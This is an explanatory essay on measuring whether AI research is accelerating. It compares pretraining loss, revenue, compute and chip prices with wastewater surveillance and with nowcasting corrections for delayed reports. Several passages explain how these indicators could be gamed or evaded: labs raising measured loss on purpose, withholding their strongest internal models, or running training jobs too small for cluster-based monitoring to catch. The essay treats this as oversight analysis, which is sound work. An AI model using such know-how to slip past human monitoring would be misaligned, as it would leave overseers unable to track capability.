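Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems by trial and error. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's counterexamples, with capability measured on the AECI.

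| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

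These examples count especially against using loss as an early warning. The one acceleration with an approximate date came in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, and OpenAI's loss kept falling at its old, slow rate throughout. An alarm based only on loss would have missed it. The steeper fall since February 2026 may still be a real warning about the next generation of models, because a base model exists well before the product built from it. But a speed multiple of 7 in loss does not imply the same multiple in capability.

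Companies could also manipulate the figure. A company trying to impress investors would want a low loss, while one that had agreed to a limit would want a high loss and could get it without making its models less useful. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model could avoid the letter "Z", which would worsen its predictions of ordinary text. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make progress. Loss is more trustworthy as one of several indicators, with no penalty attached, than as a legal or voluntary limit. Even then, each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable across companies, not the levels.

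### Revenue and economic output

Todd's favourite indicator is revenue, because it is the hardest to game. Customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more from it. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the first months of 2026.

A change in the mix of companies can also produce this apparent acceleration. OpenAI had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic by a factor of about 10. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their total goes from 11 to 45, 222.5 and about 1,429, so total growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.4-fold, although neither company has accelerated. An analyst should check each company separately before drawing conclusions from the total.

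Todd asked in May 2026 whether Anthropic would keep growing 10-fold a year once it was the larger company. Later figures suggest some slowing. Willison (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. That is 38% growth in two months, or about 7-fold a year, down from an annual rate of 81-fold in the first quarter. Two months is a short window, and a chip shortage can hold revenue down however good the models are. Revenue also arrives only after a company has built, released and sold a model, so it can confirm an acceleration in research but will rarely be the first sign of one.

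Economic output comes later still. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes the Takeoff Tracker, a set of 12 indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. The tracker builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus and includes productivity, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. In June 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff overall. Two indicators showed strong evidence, three showed mild evidence and seven were neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth.

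To assign these labels, the lab fits a trend to each indicator's data up to 2019 and simulates thousands of possible later paths around the level that the trend had reached in 2010. A reading above 95% of the simulated values counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. Because the comparison holds the trend flat from 2010, a series that kept climbing as it had before can get the strongest label. Both indicators with that label, the capital share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, kept climbing in this way. The lab chose this rule because a persistent trend towards capital is part of what it wants to detect. However, these two readings are not evidence of an acceleration in the sense of a steeper slope.

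### Which indicators to keep

A warning system for AI research needs only a few of these series, provided they would fail for different reasons. We have the clearest reasons to expect early movement in the AI-led share of research and the internal use of compute. Difficult research evaluations, with tasks that developers have never seen, test whether models have the skills that the automation figures imply. Pretraining loss covers progress from better base models, and revenue can confirm a warning from outside. Code output and headcount are poor candidates, because code output rises too easily and headcount could move in either direction. Staff surveys are worth keeping if the same people answer the same questions each time.

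Diebold and Rudebusch's result is a reason to fix the list, the definitions and the weights in advance, and to keep every figure as the company first published it. Otherwise someone will revise the indicators after the next surprise, and the system's record will look better than it was. Outsiders also need a way to check figures that only the companies can produce. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If they can draw their own sample of tasks and rate it without Claude, the AI-led share will be much harder to game.

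## Watching from outside: wastewater surveillance and the physical traces of AI development

Embedded evaluators can publish only what the company hosting them allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its broadest conclusions freely. A warning system therefore also needs signals that can be published without a company's approval.

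Epidemiologists had a similar problem with case counts, which depend on people feeling ill and getting tested. Testing sewage requires neither, and health authorities used it to detect polio long before Covid-19. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before a doctor sees a paralysed patient, but infected people shed it in their stool whether or not they feel ill.

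### From the sewer to a published trend

People infected with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, often shed its genetic material, RNA, in their faeces. Sewers carry it to a treatment plant, where staff take either a single sample or many small ones over 24 hours. Taking many samples costs more, but the result depends less on what was flowing past at one moment.

The virus is very dilute by then, so the laboratory concentrates it with filters or with particles that bind to it, or else tests the sludge that settles out of the water, because coronaviruses tend to stick to solids. It then copies the RNA into DNA and amplifies it with PCR, which roughly doubles the DNA in each cycle. The fewer cycles it takes to reach a detectable amount, the more virus the sample held. Peccia, Zulli and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*,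 found that a sample with a tenth of the virus needed about 3.5 more cycles, compared with 3.3 if each cycle had doubled the DNA perfectly.

A storm that doubles the flow of sewage halves the concentration of virus, even if infections have not changed. One correction multiplies the concentration by the day's flow and divides by the population served. Another divides it by the concentration of pepper mild mottle virus, a plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers. Rain dilutes both viruses equally, so their ratio stays the same. *Estimating the COVID-19 prevalence from wastewater*, a study in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, found the plant virus correction much more stable than the flow correction. With the flow correction, the sewage data barely showed a rise in infections that regular testing of a representative group had detected.

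The last step is smoothing, because single measurements are noisy. When Peccia and colleagues processed the same New Haven samples twice, one set of results explained only 62% to 75% of the variation in the other. Averaging the last seven days removes much of this noise, but it adds to the detection delay because the average describes the situation three days ago.

### How many infections a sample can reveal

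A balance equation links the number of infected people to the concentration at the plant:

concentration = (infected people × daily shedding per person × survival) / daily flow

Survival is the fraction of the RNA that lasts until someone takes the sample. Suppose 100 people each shed 10^9 copies of the viral RNA a day, none of it decays, and the plant receives 4 × 10^8 litres a day. The concentration is then 100 × 10^9 / (4 × 10^8) = 250 copies per litre.

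Most tests would miss that. *A Simple Method to Detect SARS-CoV-2 in Wastewater at Low Virus Concentration* gives a detection limit of 1.2 to 1.6 copies per millilitre, or 1,200 to 1,600 per litre, which would take about 480 to 650 shedders to reach in this example. *Comparison of Nanotrap® Microbiome A Particles, membrane filtration, and skim milk workflows* reports a limit of 11.5 copies per millilitre with standard PCR, which would take 4,600. Testing solids can be much more sensitive. *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids* estimates that testing at eight Californian plants could detect the virus once daily cases passed roughly one per 100,000 people. The team posted each result online within 24 hours.

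Epidemiologists can also rearrange the equation to estimate how many people are infected. *Assessment of a mass balance equation for estimating community-level prevalence of COVID-19* did this for Gainesville, Florida, assuming that each person produces 128 grams of faeces a day. The weak point is the amount of virus in each gram, which can vary by several orders of magnitude during one person's infection, according to *Early-pandemic wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 in Southern Nevada*. If the assumed average is ten times too high, the estimated number of infections will be ten times too low.

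This error matters much less for the trend. If average shedding, survival and flow stay the same from one week to the next, they cancel when the second week's concentration is divided by the first, so a doubling in concentration means a doubling in infections. Sewage is therefore a much better measure of how fast an outbreak is growing than of how large it is. A new variant that makes people shed more would look like faster spread.

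### Lead time over what?

Peccia and colleagues collected sludge almost daily from 19 March to 1 June 2020 at a wastewater plant in New Haven, Connecticut, that serves about 200,000 people. They estimated how many days the sludge data led or lagged four other measures of the outbreak.

| Comparison series | Lead of the sludge data |
|---|---|
| Positive tests, by date of the swab | 0 to 2 days |
| Percentage of tests that were positive, by date of the swab | 0 to 2 days |
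| Hospital admissions | 1 to 4 days |
| Positive tests, by date of the public report | 6 to 8 days |

The first and last rows cover the same patients and the same tests. If a patient is swabbed on Monday and the health department reports the result the following Monday, a sludge sample taken on the first Monday is a week ahead of the report but from the same day as the swab. Nearly all of the week's lead therefore came from slow test reporting. The estimates for swab dates were also consistent with sludge lagging by a day, and Peccia and colleagues concluded that sludge was not a leading indicator when tests were dated by swab.

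Even the longer lead was hypothetical, because the team froze its samples and analysed them later. A health department would have had the full lead only if it had tested each sample and published the result on the day of collection. A five-day turnaround would have cut a lead of 6 to 8 days to 1 to 3. Published leads range from about 1 to 28 days, according to *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics*. Differences in how quickly each place tested people and reported the results probably account for part of that range.

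A claimed lead for an AI indicator needs the same scrutiny. Suppose chip prices rise four months before public benchmark scores do, and companies take four months to release a finished model. The price rise then comes four months before the public scores rise, but no earlier than the companies finish the models behind those scores. It would still help a government that sees only public scores, just as sewage data helped cities where test results were reported slowly.

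### Searching for an unknown virus

A PCR test finds only the virus it was designed for, whereas untargeted sequencing reads a random selection of all the genetic material in a sample. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, the founding proposal of the Nucleic Acid Observatory project, suggested comparing such readings with historical baselines at sites around the world. Any sequence that grew exponentially would deserve attention, even if nobody could identify it.

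A new virus is hard to find among everything else in sewage. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which fewer than 0.6% of the readings came from viruses, even after the laboratory had removed most solids and bacteria. Most detectable viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants. If one reading in 100 million comes from a new human virus, a sample with a billion readings contains about 10 from that virus. If infections double every week, the next two weekly samples would contain about 20 and 40. Ten readings in a single week could be due to chance or contamination, but sustained growth at several sites would be hard to explain that way.

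The cost of detection depends heavily on the virus. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) combined sequencing data from four studies with infection rates for 11 viruses. In the first version of the paper, detection at an incidence of 1% cost about $19,000 a year for a virus like norovirus, which infects the gut, and $2.9 million for one like SARS-CoV-2.

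Spending more on sequencing gives earlier warning, but with diminishing returns. In a discussion of *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing*, a member of the Observatory explained that ten times more sequencing would lower the share of people infected at detection from 0.2% to 0.02%. In a city of a million, that is 200 people instead of 2,000. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows tenfold in about ten days, so ten times more sequencing gains only about ten days of warning.

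In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the National Wastewater Surveillance System in 2020, mainly to track known pathogens. Untargeted monitoring is much smaller in scale. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes a network called CASPER that took 1,206 samples at 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. Its results matched PCR and clinical trends for Covid-19, influenza A and the respiratory virus RSV, which is good evidence that the method works for known diseases. The sites cover 13 million people, about 5% of the 250 million whose sewage goes to a treatment plant.

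### How AI's physical traces compare

Sewage is informative for four reasons. Infected people shed virus involuntarily, so they cannot easily hide an infection. The amount of virus in sewage rises and falls with the number of infections. One sample covers a whole city, including people who never see a doctor. And sampling costs little compared with testing everyone.

The second property is weaker than it sounds. At the Californian plants, a tenfold rise in viral RNA accompanied only about a fourfold rise in reported cases. An analyst who assumed exact proportionality would have overestimated the growth in cases. A stable relationship is still usable, because the analyst can measure and correct for it.

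The table below rates six outside signals of AI development in the same way. These ratings are judgements, since none of the signals has a track record of detecting an acceleration.

| Signal | Can a company hide it? | Does it follow the pace of research? | What does it pool? | Cost to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power and satellite images | Hard for a large site | Weakly | Everyone using the site | Moderate |
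| Chip shipments | Hard | Weakly | All buyers | Low |
| GPU rental prices | Very hard | Weakly | The whole rental market | Very low |
| Public code commits by agents | Easy | Very weakly | Many developers, but few at AI companies | Low |
| Job postings | Fairly easy | Direction unclear | One company at a time | Very low |
| Release cadence | Easy | Loosely | One company at a time | Very low |

None of the six signals has all four properties of sewage. The signals that are hardest for companies to hide measure the resources available for research. Release cadence is the signal closest to the results of research, but companies control it.

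### Buildings, power and chips

A large data centre is hard to hide because almost all the electricity its chips use turns into heat. An analyst can count the cooling units in a satellite image, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work back to the number of chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers and cooling is included, so a site that can cool 100 megawatts can support about 70,000 of them. Construction takes a year or more, so analysts have plenty of notice of new capacity. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are running experiments, training a model or answering customers' questions.

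Chip sales give a more complete total. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The leading AI developers were using less than half of this, so world shipments could surge without giving their researchers any more chips.

Epoch AI therefore also estimates how much computing power each developer uses, although it calls these figures more tentative than its usual work. Chip ownership is a poor guide to use. Google, for example, rents some of its chips to Anthropic (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). An analyst has to subtract those chips from the total available to Google's own AI developers, but the terms of such deals are often private. Even so, Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of compute one of the most feasible metrics for outsiders to estimate from public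 sources.

Spending can show the trend for a single company. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers serving a rapidly growing number of customers as well as research, so a fourfold annual rise does not mean that research compute grew fourfold.

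### The price of renting a chip

Rental prices pool the decisions of many buyers who have no reason to coordinate, much as sewage pools the waste of many households. They are also available almost immediately. Todd puts the price of an H100 at about $2 an hour in early 2026, up 30% in four months. Prices had been falling by about 30% a year as chips improved. If that had continued, the price would have dropped by about 11% over those four months, so it ended up about 46% above its old trend.

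Todd watches chip prices because an hour on a chip should eventually cost about as much as the work AI can do in that hour is worth. Todd estimates that one H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker, companies might bid the hourly price of a chip towards a typical American office wage, about $50. A sustained rise in prices would then suggest that AI labour was becoming more valuable.

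A chip shortage or a popular new product would also raise the price, however. Todd suggests that the increase may simply reflect demand for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, which help customers with programming and office work. Prices are sensitive to many causes, so a rise is a better reason to investigate than to raise an alarm.

### Commits, job postings and release dates

Programmers save changes to shared code in units called commits, and many projects publish theirs. Some coding agents add a line to each commit crediting themselves, so anyone can count the public commits that include it. But users can remove the line, and AI companies keep most of their research code private, so the count mostly shows how quickly programmers elsewhere are adopting agents. It also rises when agents split the same work into more commits. Code output is a poor indicator inside the companies for a similar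 reason.

Job postings are easy to collect but as ambiguous as headcount. The mix of roles is more informative than the total. If a company stopped advertising for junior research engineers but kept hiring people to choose projects and check results, automation would be a plausible explanation, though so would a hiring freeze or a move towards hiring by referral.

Releases are easy to date. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and that Mythos followed two months later. But companies choose when to release their models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 because of concerns about AI improving itself. A gap in releases during 2027 could therefore reflect a deliberate pause.

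### Progress that hardware does not show

The biggest problem for outside observers is progress that needs no extra hardware. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than growth in computing power had, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. According to Faisal, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

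An estimate by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, shows how an outsider can end up too high. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, analysts count the active ones. Nesov had inferred the size of the Claude Opus 4 models partly from what Anthropic charges for them, and had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each. That gives 6 × 120 × (650 billion)², or about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov revised the guesses in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Because size enters the formula squared, cutting it by less than a third and halving the token ratio lowered the estimate fourfold.

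An earlier correction went in the same direction. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Both corrections concern one company, though, and the later one covers "most" of its 2026 models. Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so estimates for other developers may be more accurate.

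Errors in compute estimates would distort the trend only if they changed over time, as with shedding rates. Epoch AI uses capability scores and compute estimates to calculate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If the compute estimates were accurate for last year's models but four times too high for this year's, the true fall would be 24-fold, and outsiders would have credited much of the improvement in algorithms to hardware.

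Estimates of algorithmic progress were already very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found values ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. With a range that wide, outsiders could not tell from these estimates alone whether the pace had doubled.

Some algorithmic progress also comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods contributed a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. A company doesn't need a larger building to filter its training text more carefully, so satellite images would not show this kind of progress.

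AI research could accelerate without changing the growth of hardware. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make each operation six times as effective every year, so that effective compute grows 24-fold. If AI systems then take over more of the research and double the pace of algorithmic progress, there are two sixfold gains a year and effective compute grows 144-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that growth is about 1.6 times as fast, but someone counting chips would still see fourfold growth. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish suggests that progress may speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

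Individual training runs are also small next to the world's stock of chips. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 25,000 of them can perform 10^26 operations in just under four months. Those chips would be about 0.1% of the world total in May 2026 and draw around 35 megawatts, so they could fit in part of one large data centre. backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, sees this as very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. McCandlish says Anthropic now recommends lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Regulators would then depend even more on what companies report, because a run of that size needs only a tenth as many chips over the same period.

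### What outsiders can still measure

Observers of hardware can still see one limit on research, the supply of chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles effective labour while research compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast, compared with twice as fast if both double. A company whose researchers get more out of AI therefore has a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments, and a large enough expansion should eventually appear in its spending and power use. The main uncertainty is how much of the new capacity goes to customers. Outsiders could reduce that uncertainty using the allocation figures Anthropic has begun to publish.

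Hardware data are also useful in the way flow data are at a wastewater treatment plant. Flow alone doesn't measure infections, but epidemiologists need it to interpret the concentration of virus. An analyst who knows how much compute went into a model can judge how much of its improvement came from something else. If public capability scores kept rising at 14 points a year while training compute stopped growing, better algorithms or data would be the likely reason.

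For closed models, this calculation depends on guesses like Nesov's. It would be better to start with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and count their parameters, and some developers state how many tokens they trained on. Repeating the calculation for each new open model would give a series with much smaller errors. The best open models are some months behind the closed ones, so an acceleration at the leading companies would appear late in this series, if it spread to open models at all.

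## Correcting for delayed and missing reports

Late data also make the most recent period look quieter than it was, because some of its events have not been recorded yet. Statisticians call this right truncation, since the missing events would appear at the right-hand edge of a graph over time.

Suppose an outbreak grows by 20 cases a week. The health department hears of half the cases in the week they occur, 80% by the end of the following week, 95% a week after that, and all of them after three weeks. At the end of week 5, the department's records look like this.

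| Week | Actual cases | Cases known at the end of week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 140 | 133 |
| 4 | 160 | 128 |
| 5 | 180 | 90 |

The known cases peak in week 3 and then fall by about a third, although the outbreak has grown every week. A week later, the false peak will be in week 4.

### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by sorting reports into a table called a reporting triangle, according to the date of the event and the delay before they heard of it.

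| Week of the case | Same week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 120 |
| 3 | 70 | 42 | 21 | | 133 |
| 4 | 80 | 48 | | | 128 |
| 5 | 90 | | | | 90 |

The empty cells are reports that have yet to arrive. Weeks 1 and 2 are complete, and 110 of their 220 cases became known in the same week, which is 50%. The same two rows give 80% after one week and 95% after two. The estimate for each recent week is then

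estimated total = events known so far / share normally known after that delay.

The corrected counts are 133 / 0.95 = 140 for week 3, 128 / 0.80 = 160 for week 4, and 90 / 0.50 = 180 for week 5, which match the real outbreak.

Estimating the delays from all 571 known cases makes reporting look faster than it is, because slow reports from recent weeks have not yet arrived. Of those cases, 350, or 61%, arrived in the same week, and using that share would put week 5 at only 147 cases.

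With small numbers, the correction is much less certain. If 60% of events are normally known after three months and analysts know of three, they should expect 3 / 0.6 = 5 in total. But by luck they might already have heard of all of them. If they know of k events, and each had a probability p of reaching them by now, the probability that m more are missing is roughly

C(m + k − 1, m) × p^k × (1 − p)^m,

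where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With k = 3 and p = 0.6, there is a 22% chance that nothing is missing and a 10% chance that the true total is eight or more. With 300 known events, the estimate would be 500 and the 95% range only about 465 to 535.

The correction also assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose staff shortages in week 5 mean that only 40% of cases are reported on time. The department then knows of 72 cases, divides by the usual 50% and estimates 144. This suggests a fall from the previous week's 160, although cases rose to 180. The department cannot tell from the initial count alone whether reporting has slowed or cases have fallen.

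### A live test in German hospitals

In November 2021, Germany tied its Covid-19 restrictions to the number of hospitalised cases per 100,000 people over seven days, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9. The count assigned each patient to the day a health authority registered the positive test, so a person who tested positive on 1 December and entered hospital on 12 December raised the figure for 1 December. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) found that the figure published on the day itself included only 50% to 60% of the eventual total. After two weeks it included about 85%, and after 70 days more than 3% was still missing.

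The rules used the first published value and ignored later corrections, so the thresholds applied unevenly across states. Bremen usually had more than 75% of its hospitalisations on record the same day, while Saxony had less than 50%. A first value of 3 therefore corresponded to a final value below 4 in Bremen but above 6, the second threshold, in Saxony.

Eight teams tried to correct the figures as the epidemic unfolded, so they could not adjust their methods after seeing the final values. Six teams were academic, one came from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, and one came from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, they estimated the final value for that day and each of the 28 days before it, with 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. The organisers registered the scoring rules at the start and used the data as of 8 August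 2022 as the final values.

The scoring rule favored intervals that reflected the actual uncertainty. The score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the final value falls outside it, and lower is better. If the final value is 1,110, an interval of 900 to 1,100 scores 200 + 40 × 10 = 600, while an interval of 850 to 1,150 contains the value and scores 300.

Most methods reduced the error of the uncorrected data by about 80%, and the best, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, by about 90%. The 95% intervals, which should contain the final value 95 times in 100, were less successful. The Ilmenau intervals came close to that rate for most delays, and those of a simple model from Karlsruhe did well for the most recent days, but the other six models' intervals were too narrow at every delay. For dates four weeks in the past, some models' intervals contained only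 a few of the final values.

The intervals did worst where the data were most complete, because most teams had assumed that reports stop after about 40 days, which was too early. The interval for the latest day was wide enough to cover the resulting error, but the interval for a date four weeks back was narrow and slightly too low. The Ilmenau and Karlsruhe teams based their intervals on the errors in their own earlier nowcasts, while most others derived theirs from a model's assumptions. A third team later switched to using past errors, and its coverage improved.

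In mid-November, Saxony's overwhelmed hospitals fell behind with their reports, and this growing delay led most models to underestimate hospitalisations just when the situation was worst. The Ilmenau model predicted hospitalisations from confirmed cases, assuming that a constant share of cases would end up in hospital. When the milder Omicron variant arrived in January 2022, that share fell and the model's estimates were too high.

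The counts treated as the truth also kept changing as late reports arrived. Late reports were collected for 259 days after the first day of the study, but for only 100 days after the last. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts*, a later evaluation of the same nowcasts, instead used the data as they stood on 8 February 2024. Wolffram and colleagues concluded that it would have been better to give every date the same number of days to collect reports.

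### Revisions and data vintages

Hospital counts mostly rise as reports come in, but economic estimates can move in either direction, sometimes without any change in the underlying data. Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden (2002) studied a well-known case, the output gap, in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustain without pushing up inflation. Central banks use it to set interest rates. Economists often estimate it by fitting a trend to past output and measuring how far current output lies above or below the trend.

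Orphanides and van Norden estimated the American output gap in three ways. The real-time estimate used the data as they stood in the quarter in question. The "quasi-real" estimate used the revised data, but only up to that quarter. The final estimate used the full revised series, including later quarters. Data revisions explain the difference between the first two estimates, and the later quarters, which change where the trend seems to have been, explain the difference between the last two.

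The total revisions were about as large as the output gap itself, and the real-time estimates were especially poor around turning points, when central banks most needed them. Most of the revisions came from fitting a trend at the end of a series, before later data were available, and a smaller part came from corrections to the original data.

A speed multiple has the same weakness because it depends on the slope at the end of the series. After a one-off jump, the multiple rises sharply and then falls back to 1, even though nobody has revised any scores.

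Any method for detecting an acceleration therefore needs testing on the versions of the data that were available at the time, as Diebold and Rudebusch did with the Leading Economic Index. This also applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, since new test results can change old models' scores. If someone in 2028 uses that year's version of the index to test whether an alarm would have worked in 2026, the test will include information that no observer had in 2026.

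### A reporting triangle for AI models

A public capability score arrives after three delays. The developer uses the model internally before releasing it, evaluators then need time to test it, and the index maintainers must add the results, which may arrive over months. Reviews of internal models are slow too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 and concludes that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

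The following triangle uses invented numbers. Each row contains the frontier models that developers began using internally in one quarter, grouped by how long they took to receive a public score.

| Quarter of first internal use | Scored in the same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | | 3 |
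| 4 | 1 | | | 1 |

The known totals drop sharply after quarter 2, but delays in reporting scores could explain the drop. In the two complete quarters, only 2 of 10 models had a score by the end of the same quarter, and 6 of 10 had one by the end of the next. Dividing the known totals by these shares gives estimates of 3 / 0.6 = 5 models for quarter 3 and 1 / 0.2 = 5 for quarter 4. These estimates show no sign of a collapse in development, but they are too uncertain to show much else. By the formula above, the total for quarter 4 could be anywhere from 1 to 11 with about 90% probability. The shares are also uncertain because they come from just ten models. If the true share after one quarter were 45% or 75%, the estimate for quarter 3 would be 6.7 or 4.

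Observers could reduce this uncertainty by collecting more data, for instance by including more developers. The larger problem is which models are missing.

### When the strongest models are missing

Dividing the number of reports received so far by the share that has usually arrived by that point works if late reports resemble prompt ones. AI developers decide what to release, and they may hold a model back because it is unusually capable. The delay then depends on the quantity that observers want to estimate. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". The German figures had a milder version of this problem, since reporting tends to slow when hospitals are full.

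Suppose a developer has five models with scores of 150, 152, 154, 158 and 162, and releases only the three weakest. An analyst using the reporting triangle may correctly estimate that there are five models. But if the analyst assumes that the two unreleased models resemble the three released ones, they will estimate a best score only slightly above 154, when it is actually 162. This error matters because the best score is far more useful than the number of models for judging whether research has sped up.

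Some models never become public. They never enter a completed row of the triangle, so its 60% is a share of only the models that do become public, and waiting longer does not correct this. Anthropic, for example, decided not to release Model 2, the internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, so it might never have been reported by the normal route.

A change in how long companies hold models back also distorts the slope. If the public series shows internal progress after a lag, then

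public rate = internal rate × (1 − change in lag / time elapsed).

Suppose a developer's internal models improve at 28 points a year, twice the earlier rate of 14, while the delay before the public sees that progress grows from two months to eight over one year. The public then sees only six months of internal progress that year, or 14 points, so the doubling is invisible. Conversely, if the delay shrinks from eight months to two over a year, the public sees eighteen months of progress in that year, and a steady pace looks like a 50% acceleration.

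Outsiders who don't know the lag can still calculate the internal rate under different assumptions about how the lag changed. If public scores rise by 14 points in a year, the internal rate was about 11 points a year if the lag shrank by three months, 14 if it stayed constant, about 19 if it grew by three months, and 28 if it grew by six. Publishing this range would be more honest than publishing a single corrected figure, because the public scores alone cannot show which assumption is right.

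### How internal models changed Anthropic's estimate

The best real example comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The earlier estimate was about 1.7 and came from the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, which describes the developer's tests of the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this earlier figure and attributes the increase to additional internal models that METR included.

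The change is in the direction one would expect if the missing models were stronger than the trend, but it is modest. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user reads the current trend from METR's graph as 29 points a year. A multiple of 1.9 puts the baseline at about 15 points a year, and on that baseline a multiple of 1.7 would put the current trend at about 26. The gap between the two estimates is much smaller than the uncertainty in either, and Bot Mutiny notes that alternative analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

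Some of the increase may also come from models that Anthropic finished after it published the Haiku card, rather than from late reporting. Orphanides and van Norden's method could separate the two effects. An analyst would first add only the models that already existed when the card came out, to measure the effect of missing reports, and then add the newer ones.

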